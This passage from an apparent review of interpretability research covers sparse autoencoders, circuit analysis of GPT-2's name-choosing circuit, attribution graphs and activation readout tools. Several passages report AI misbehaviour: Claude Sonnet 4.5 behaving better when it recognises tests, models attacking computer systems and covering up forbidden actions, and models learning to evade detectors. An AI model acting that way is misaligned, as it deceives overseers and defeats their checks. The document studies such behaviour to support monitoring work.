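Marks also described a use that falls between known and unknown concepts, where a researcher knows which concept she wants to remove but has no examples that isolate it. For example, a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies might rely on gender, when gender and occupation go together in all the available data. With an SAE, she can look for features whose names concern gender and switch them off. Marks considers such problems more valuable than finding faults that nobody anticipated, which he thinks accounts for only about 35% of the value of interpretability. He concedes that deleting gendered words works well on the standard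 version of this task, so the demonstration was less impressive than it first seemed.

### Hypotheses from headlines, speeches and chatbot answers

The main evidence for discovery comes from a 2025 study in which Rajiv Movva and colleagues, the same five researchers who wrote the position paper, analysed headlines and congressional speeches. They used an SAE trained on embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text. For headlines, the features it listed included protests, economic inequality and cats. For speeches, they included price gouging and criticism of Congress for inaction. A statistical model selected the features that best predicted readers' engagement with the headlines and the speaker's party for the speeches. A language model then named the selected features, and each name became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers.

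Since a feature's name can be wrong, the researchers had a language model label held-out texts for the named concept, then tested whether those labels, rather than the feature itself, predicted the outcome. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or a language model asked to propose ideas. Human raters also found the SAE's hypotheses more helpful.

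A feature may predict an outcome just because both are related to something else. For example, if one party's speeches in a dataset are mostly older, a feature for outdated phrases will predict party. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers control for such factors. Features can also appear predictive by chance, since about 3,300 of 65,536 irrelevant features would pass an ordinary 5% significance test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines SAEs with methods for testing many hypotheses together.

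Jiang and colleagues used an SAE to compare datasets. They ran every text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of the SAE's features were active in it. For each feature, they then subtracted the share of texts containing it in one dataset from the share in the other. They tested this on film descriptions of different genres and answers written in different tones. A language model rated how well the five largest differences matched the known difference in genre or tone, giving 1 for the same concept and 0.5 for a related one. The ratings averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

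Jiang and colleagues then compared answers from xAI's Grok-4 with those from nine other leading models, without specifying a difference to look for. Using the SAE, they found signs that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often, and a language model that read the answers confirmed a difference of 20 percentage points. Across their comparisons, using language models alone took about two to eight times as many tokens as using the SAE. They also hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE exposed the combinations, while a language model asked to find correlations often missed them, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. *LatentDiff* (2026) uses SAEs to compare image collections at a scale of millions of images.

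Llama only processed the answers in the Grok-4 comparison, so an outsider could do the same with any closed model's output. But the result describes Grok-4's text, not its activations. Much of the evidence for discovery likewise describes text rather than a model's activations, including the DeepMind team's own success. Their SAE highlighted a feature for question marks, which led them to find that their harmless examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

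Narrow tools sometimes lead to the same kind of discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated human text from ChatGPT's mainly by responding to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts in their dataset more often ended with a full stop. They later ran an ordinary probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of varied text and found that it also responded most to punctuation. An SAE still has the advantage of splitting a difference into several separately named parts.

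There is less evidence that SAEs can discover unexpected things inside a model. Peng and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on how a model plans a rhyme, which used graphs built from similar features. However, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of behaviours planted in small models, left SAEs out of its main results because they produced too much noise on prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour. Peng and colleagues are probably right about where SAEs are most useful, but the evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery comes mainly from studies of text.

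### What the list leaves out

An SAE covers many concepts, but not everything in its layer. The most direct gap is the reconstruction error. In the worked example, the SAE missed only 1% of the squared length of h, and the missing part was 0.4 × (0, −0.8, 0.6). If that direction stood for a fifth concept, the code would contain no trace of it, so a small average error does not guarantee that the SAE lists every concept. The DeepMind team found that probes did slightly worse on an SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the error did contain relevant information. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a feature, they added the error back afterwards to keep any information it contained.

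Features can also divide up concepts in awkward ways. Paulo and Belrose discuss a general feature for words starting with L that fails to activate on "lion" because a more specific lion feature activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "lion" by adding two perpendicular arrows of length 1, one for the initial letter and one for the animal. Using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along their sum reproduces the activation just as well with a value of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41. Under top-k, it also takes up one place instead of two. Someone who trusted the name "starts with L" would then wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter of "lion".

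A longer list doesn't necessarily help, because one feature in a small SAE can become several narrower ones in a larger SAE. The maker of an SAE may also deliberately leave features off the published list. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has names for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features. Jiang and colleagues, who used this SAE, think the other 4,015 names may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features, which are the ones a safety investigator would most want to see.

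The most serious doubt is whether a layer has a single list of features to find. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means the same direction. For a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

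Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some unmatched features are still intelligible. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had no counterpart in a second SAE, although its name scored 0.865. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore miss features that another run would have found. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that SAEs that behave similarly do not necessarily have the same features.

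*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic account. The team trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the other 95. Many features turned up in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The figure may be higher partly because these SAEs had fewer features, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs. A looser matching rule, which compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to share a match, may also have raised it.

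Removing unstable features also did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. The unstable features of different SAEs collectively covered much the same region of activation space, but each run seems to divide that region differently.

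These results are reassuring for ordinary text, but less so for safety. A feature active only when a model considered deceiving its developers would contribute almost nothing to average reconstruction, however important it was. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so rarer features are harder to reproduce.

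Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of a model's features. Some researchers had hoped for a complete list so that they could confirm, for example, that a model would never lie. An investigator who finds an SAE feature that seems to concern deception can follow it up, but she learns very little if she finds none, because the model may represent deception in a way that this SAE missed.

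Training more SAEs helps only with features that recur fairly often. A feature with a 50% chance of appearing in each run has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five runs, while a feature with a 5% chance per run has only a 23% chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often across runs, with little loss of reconstruction quality. This makes the list more reproducible but leaves out features that appear in only a few runs.

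## Circuit analysis: testing a proposed mechanism and tracing an unknown one

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a model turns features into an answer, which even a perfect list of a layer's features would not show. A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Usually researchers propose a mechanism and then change activations to see whether the model behaves as they predicted. Since 2025 they have also been able to start from a single output, map what contributed to it and look for a mechanism in the map.

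### Swapping one activation

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, most readers would finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt (the clean run) and saves its activations. She then runs the model on the second prompt (the corrupted run), but replaces one activation with its saved value and lets the model compute everything after that point as usual.

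Let D be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The effect of the swap is

share restored = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

Suppose D is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 1.4 after the swap. The share restored is (1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.7, so swapping this one activation undoes 70% of the change. A component that works against the right answer can have a negative share.

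Repeating the swap at different layers and positions shows where information travels. The original output is fully restored by swapping the changed word's vector before the first layer, since nothing else differs between the prompts, or by swapping the last position's vector after the final layer, since the model computes its answer from that vector. By testing the layers in between, a researcher can see roughly where the effect moves from the changed word's position to the last one.

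Patching can't detect a component whose activation is the same in both runs. Both prompts call for a person's name, so a component that represents only this fact has a share of zero, even if the model could not answer without it. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find, which is why researchers mostly use patching to test hypotheses.

The direction of the swap also affects the conclusion. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to produce "Mary". Putting one head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, which suggests that this head alone is responsible for it. But if its corrupted activation is put into the clean run, the answer doesn't change, which suggests that the head plays no role.

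To switch a component off, a researcher has to replace its output with another value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that replacing it with zero gave noisy results, and they point out that later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual average. They instead used its average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place and removes the information about which name occurs twice.

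### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which makes that name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

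A person could get the same answers by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occur twice, and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that different groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out much the same steps.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output. Ordinary patching is hard to interpret here because changing one head also changes the later heads that use its output. Their variant, path patching, changes a head's output only along the routes to a chosen destination and keeps the other heads on the way at their original values. With the final scores as the destination, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, counting from zero) stood out as raising the right name's lead.

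These heads gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention, so they might copy whichever name they attend to. To check, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

The researchers then made the name movers the destination, to find out why these heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect. Corrupting what these four send to the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The four heads, which the researchers named S-inhibition heads (S for subject), evidently steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition.

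The earlier heads could pass on either the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from sentences where only one of these differed. Changing the position reduced the model's lead at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names while keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect. The earlier heads therefore mostly pass on a position in the sentence, which is not part of the simple rule.

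Some heads had no role in the rule, including two negative name movers, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid heavy penalties for confident mistakes. When they switched off all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors redundancy.

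Backup heads are a problem for any experiment that removes components. Switching off the name movers lowers the logit difference of 3.56 by only 5 percent, or about 0.18, so a researcher who relied on that test alone would conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching avoids this mistake by preventing the backup heads from reacting, but the researcher must first choose a path to examine.

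### Faithful, complete and minimal

The finished circuit contains 26 heads and makes up 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. Wang and colleagues set three criteria to test whether it explained the behaviour well.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model when every other head is switched off. If F is the average lead of the right name, M the model and C the circuit, then

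|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

so the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's lead of 3.56.

Faithfulness can't reveal missing parts when a model has spares. Suppose a model contains two separate routes to the answer and a researcher finds only one. Her circuit is perfectly faithful. But if she removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still answers correctly. A complete circuit should therefore keep matching the model whatever set of heads, K, she removes from both:

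|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could try only some of them. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps. A search that built up K one step at a time to maximize the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. The circuit is therefore missing something important, but nobody could tell what it was from the sets the search found, which mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious meaning.

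A minimal circuit has no useless parts. Removing one head may have no effect until others are removed too, because spare heads can take over its role. For each head, Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head matter. They found such a set for every head, though the effect of then removing the head was sometimes only about 1% of the model's lead.

They also tested a cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Removing whole classes of heads showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete, which favours the full circuit, but the search algorithm found similarly large gaps in both. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is the right one.

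The explanation also predicts that repeating both names should confuse the model, because it picks the name that has not been repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence for the general idea that the model detects repetition, but not for the role of each of the 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit.

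The account also leaves out the MLPs. Switching off any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but switching off all of these MLPs together left the model unable to do the task.

The circuit is now so well known that it is a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that reports the name movers in GPT-2 small may simply have read about them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 lists the circuit's parts from memory. GPT-5 correctly gives 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers and 10.7 as a negative one, but wrongly lists 7.6 as an S-inhibition head.

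### Stricter tests and rival circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests. The paper treated a circuit as a set of connections between heads and MLPs, and switched off a connection by feeding in the activation from an altered prompt. For example, one circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The altered prompt replaces 1973 with 1901, so the war no longer has to end after 1973.

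Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit outperforms the model on about half of the prompts, between 40% and 60%. Their independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is unrelated to the original model's. To test minimality, they added random paths to the circuit, which presumably do nothing, and measured the effect of removing connections from those paths. A connection in the circuit fails if removing it has no more effect than removing one from a random path.

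| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (built by hand) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Computing the proportion of a token (built by hand) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern (small transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation (small transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between two names (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
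| Choosing a later year (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The first two circuits come from programs that other researchers had compiled into transformers, so Shi and colleagues already knew the right answer. Both circuits passed, which is reassuring. The other four came from trained networks, and none passed every test. Removing about 20% of the connections in the names circuit, or about half of those in the years circuit, did not make either much less faithful.

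The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scored 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not show a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

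The circuits did much better in milder tests that compared them with random ones. The names and years circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the model. The circuits clearly contain connections that matter, even if they don't contain exactly the right ones.

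The results also depended on how Shi and colleagues removed components. When they replaced activations with those from altered prompts, removing the names circuit damaged performance more than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. Perhaps replacing every activation produces the model's normal behaviour on the altered prompt, while replacing only those in the circuit produces a mixture of two runs that the model never encounters. Whatever the cause, a large drop in performance after removing a circuit is not enough to show that the circuit is good.

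A more serious problem is that several circuits may fit the same behaviour. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for a computer to enumerate the candidate explanations. In every case, more than one explanation passed the tests. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation.

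Even one unit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit is active only when both of its inputs are active. It computes AND if activity stands for "true", but OR if activity stands for "false", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. No experiment on that unit alone can show which interpretation is right, so the researcher has to find out what the rest of the network does with the signal. In a large model, she can never list every alternative explanation, so a circuit that passes its tests is at best the strongest candidate tried so far.

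The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits rather than individual circuits. The best methods either estimated the effect of each connection from gradients or learned which connections to keep. A separate part tests methods for locating where a model stores a particular variable. A method that learns from examples of successful swaps did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

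### Tracing one prompt

Wang and colleagues began their work on the names circuit with a behaviour they understood, a set of prompt templates and a good idea of what to vary. An investigator who wants to know why a model gave one strange answer may have none of these. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that starts from a single prompt and maps the influences on the model's answer in an attribution graph.

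The method first needs units that people can name. An SAE reconstructs an activation, but tracing a circuit requires knowing how a layer transforms its input. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a transcoder, a related network that takes the input to an MLP and predicts its output through a sparse set of features. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which behaves roughly like the original but uses features instead of neurons.

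An approximate match is not enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms equal to the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's predictions at every layer and position. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the vectors at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another is the product of an activation and a connection strength.

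Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and a feature that promotes the answer "Paris" receives an input of 4.0.

| Source | Activation × strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "France" feature | 2.0 × 1.2 | 2.4 |
| "Capital city" feature | 1.5 × 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Error term | | 0.4 |

The graph would have an arrow from each of these sources to the "Paris" feature. An error term contributes to the feature's activation, but what it represents is unknown. Here it contributes 0.4 out of 4.0, so it leaves only a small part of the activation unexplained. If it contributed 3.0, the graph would not explain why the feature was active.

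Even a short prompt can activate thousands of features, so software prunes the graph. It estimates how much each feature influences the output, both directly and through other features. In the example, "France" supplies 60% of the input to the "Paris" feature. If "Paris" supplies half of the input to the final score, the route from "France" through "Paris" accounts for 30% of the score's input. The software then drops the features with the least influence, which can remove a weak but essential one. A person groups the remaining features by meaning and describes what happened.

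This analysis describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer differently from the original. The researchers therefore suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on the method at Anthropic, compares the approach to biology in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, in that researchers switch off the part they think does something and see whether the model stops doing it. Backup components can spoil this check too, as they did in GPT-2 small.

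Fixing the attention patterns also leaves a large gap. In the sentence about Mary and John, a graph could show information flowing from "Mary" to the answer, but not why the name movers attended to "Mary", which the S-inhibition heads explain. In July 2025, Anthropic published an extension that traces which features made a head attend to a given position. In May 2026, it added HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying attention heads, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

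### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known result from attribution graphs concerns how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry. Anthropic's researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with a line ending in "rabbit". A model that writes one token at a time could do this by improvising until the last word and then looking for a rhyme that fits, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing a line that leads to it. A reader can't tell from the text alone which method the model used, because both produce a sensible couplet.

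The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers had expected the model to improvise. Arrows led from these features to the last word of the second line and to some of the words before it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the end of the first line, the model wrote a different second line, ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although that word doesn't rhyme with the first line.

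This result is convincing because the researchers intervened several words before the rhyme and changed the words leading up to it as well as the rhyme itself. It also shows how exploration and hypothesis testing can work together. The researchers had a question about planning but did not set up the method to search for rabbits. They used the graph to find specific features at a specific place, which they could then test. Ameisen says a model's output is often determined several tokens ahead, but a few couplets aren't enough to establish how common this is outside poetry.

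Published examples give too favourable an impression of the method. Anthropic's researchers said they got a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even successful graphs captured only a fraction of the computation. They judged for themselves what was "satisfying", so the figure can't be compared with the 87% for the names circuit. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, while coding agents can work through thousands of times as many tokens.

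Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a short study that uses circuit analysis to examine how a persona changes the Assistant's response. The team asks readers to treat the study like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Anthropic also helped release software in 2025 that lets outsiders draw attribution graphs for some small downloadable models.

### Understanding everything

Circuit research originally aimed to explain far more than one sentence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes Chris Olah as one of the first to try to understand all the parts of a network systematically. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presents work on superposition as the foundation for such longer-term goals.

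In 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) says the team was disappointed by its own and others' progress towards it. Several of the team's reasons are familiar from the names circuit and from SAEs. Self-repair, the behaviour of the backup heads, makes experiments that remove components harder to interpret. Superposition may spread a feature across layers. The reconstruction error of SAEs and similar methods shows no sign of disappearing. Nanda and colleagues also point out that agents sample text, call tools and work over many turns, so a complete account would have to cover far more than one forward pass.

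Another reason is that partial understanding has often been enough. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the rest of the model worked. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Changing activations can have side effects, however, and Nanda and colleagues warn that it is hard to verify that the behaviour depends on the model recognising a test.

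They now recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and trying the simplest methods first. They came to this view partly through their work on SAEs. In the first six months they reduced reconstruction error but learned little about whether SAEs could make any given activation interpretable, since nobody knew how small the error had to be. They learned much more when they tested SAEs on particular tasks. They regard ambitious work as one bet among several and don't call for it to stop, but they think an additional researcher would probably achieve more on practical problems.

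Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting the networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways to describe what a model is doing at other levels of abstraction.

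Lindsey argues that interpretability is needed because models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore wants to monitor activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't express in text, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. It has narrowed its aim but still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

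Some researchers think it is a mistake to judge work by its usefulness over a period as short as six to 18 months. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that open-ended curiosity drives many important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how theirs would be used. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest improvements. Even if both are right about the history of science, the best approach for interpretability depends on how soon dangerous models arrive. Nanda and colleagues give particular weight to the possibility that human-level AI is two to five years away, in which case a programme that needs twenty years would come too late to help.

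Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking only for himself, offers the most detailed defence in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. The programmer learns a little from each printout but may keep wrong assumptions that a proper debugger would expose at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, so he prefers explanations of why a method works to methods that happen to work on current models.

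Gao thinks the ambitious approach does have a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from their explanations, or remove everything outside a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room to improve, but researchers have little incentive to adopt tests that make their results look worse.

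His best evidence comes from a newer kind of circuit. Gao's team trained models whose weights are mostly zero, so each part connects to only a few others, and explained behaviours in them with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The names circuit, which explained a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, used 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao's team also used a somewhat harder test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text rather than over sentences from the same task.

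This is a large improvement, but it comes from building a different model. Studying the sparse models reveals little directly about how GPT-2 small, let alone a frontier model, chooses a name. Gao acknowledges the difficulty and guesses that researchers will be able to extend the technique to existing models. He also says that randomly chosen parts of the sparse models are much less interpretable than the parts in the published circuits. His nearer-term goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018, which might reveal patterns that recur in larger models. He sees Anthropic's attribution graphs as another ambitious approach that gives up some rigour to work on frontier models.

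A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because models absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the parts relevant to one question doesn't solve the problem, since a perfect answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. The commenter used to hope for good approximate arguments but became less optimistic because of self-repair and negative heads. The commenter still wants the work to continue, because it seems more likely than practical methods to remain useful for very different AI systems.

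Another commenter makes a stronger case for seeking a deeper account of how a model works. If developers train a model against a practical detector, it may learn to evade the detector. A researcher who understood the cause of a fault could correct it directly, and the deeper account might also be harder for the model to evade. These are good reasons to want such an account, though they don't make it easier to get.

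The newest defence would remove the need for replacement models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers should study a network's own neurons and connections instead of first extracting features. He retrained the image model InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. He now finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he and his colleagues had once found almost none interpretable. He got broadly legible networks at every size he tried, over a 300-fold range.

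He also thinks many neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings started with one meaning and gained others connected to it. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the combination looks arbitrary in the finished network. If he is right, researchers could trace circuits through the original weights, without a transcoder or error terms. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that much of the excitement came from OpenAI employees outside interpretability, while specialists, including Gao, were more restrained.

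Their caution seems justified. Wang and colleagues could say quite precisely what a name mover does, but when they removed several parts together, the rest of the network behaved in ways that the names of the parts did not predict.

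## Readouts in words: the Jacobian lens, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Describing an attribution graph in words may take a person hours, and the labels on SAE features are often wrong. Three newer tools turn activations into words directly, though they are built in very different ways.

| Tool | Input | How researchers make it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens (J-lens) | One activation vector | Average the model's derivatives over many prompts | A ranked list of tokens |
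| Activation oracle | One or more vectors and a question | Fine-tune a copy of the model on questions with known answers | An answer |
| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | Usually one vector | Train one model to describe activations and another to rebuild them from the descriptions | A short description |

### Words the model might use

Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers wanted to know which words a model becomes more likely to write, now or later, when an activation changes slightly. On a single prompt, the answer comes from a Jacobian, a table whose entries each give the rate at which one number in the final layer's vector changes as one number in the activation changes slightly. For Qwen3-8B, the table would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

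A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with whatever that prompt happens to require. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers average over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual-stream vector after layer ℓ at position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own last step, which rescales the vector and converts it into a score for every token:

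scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h)

The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

Suppose vectors hold only two numbers, and the last step scores "chess" by the first number and "soccer" by the second. The Jacobian has rows (0.2, 0.6) and (1, 1) on one prompt, and (0.2, −0.6) and (1, 1) on another. Averaging cancels the 0.6 and −0.6, leaving rows (0.2, 0) and (1, 1). The J-lens multiplies an activation of (2, 0.5) by this average to get (0.4, 2.5), so it ranks "soccer" first. An older method, the logit lens, applies the last step directly to the activation and ranks "chess" first. The logit lens misreads activations when a network represents a concept differently at different depths. In Anthropic's tests, the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers, but the J-lens also gave intelligible words in earlier ones.

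In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copied word "crookedly", the lens's top words included "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine" and finally "seven" in later ones. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens listed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".

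The J-lens reads only a small part of an activation. Typically no more than about 25 words are meaningfully active at once, and together their directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. But this part has a large effect on what a model can report. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part made from J-lens directions, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping one concept's J-lens part for another's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

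The remainder can still affect what the model does. When the researchers gave the model a passage that called for an adjective and asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readout. It appeared only when they asked for the part of speech. So a word's absence from the readout doesn't show that the model isn't using the property it names.

The lens also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to write. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and mainly show the next token in the last few layers.

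Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the work, replicated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior colleagues. They averaged over only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. In Anthropic's comparisons, ten prompts had worked almost as well as 1,000. The number of backward passes, the computations that produce derivatives, grows with the number of prompts times the length of the vector. For Qwen3-8B, 25 prompts would take roughly 100,000 passes and 1,000 would take about four million. The team also tried a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, where four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. The resulting lens seemed reasonable, though they did not check it thoroughly.

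Their replication also shows how much the readout depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. Several that mean roughly "what does this mean" ranked highly after ambiguous text, such as a line that looked like prose until an unexpected line break suggested a poem. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent the same thing but have no single token for it, so the lens can't show it.

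### Questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts activations as part of its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the example of three activations from a film review. The prompt names the layer, leaves three placeholder tokens and asks whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one activation, v, to the vector h at each placeholder, first scaling v to the same length as h:

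h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

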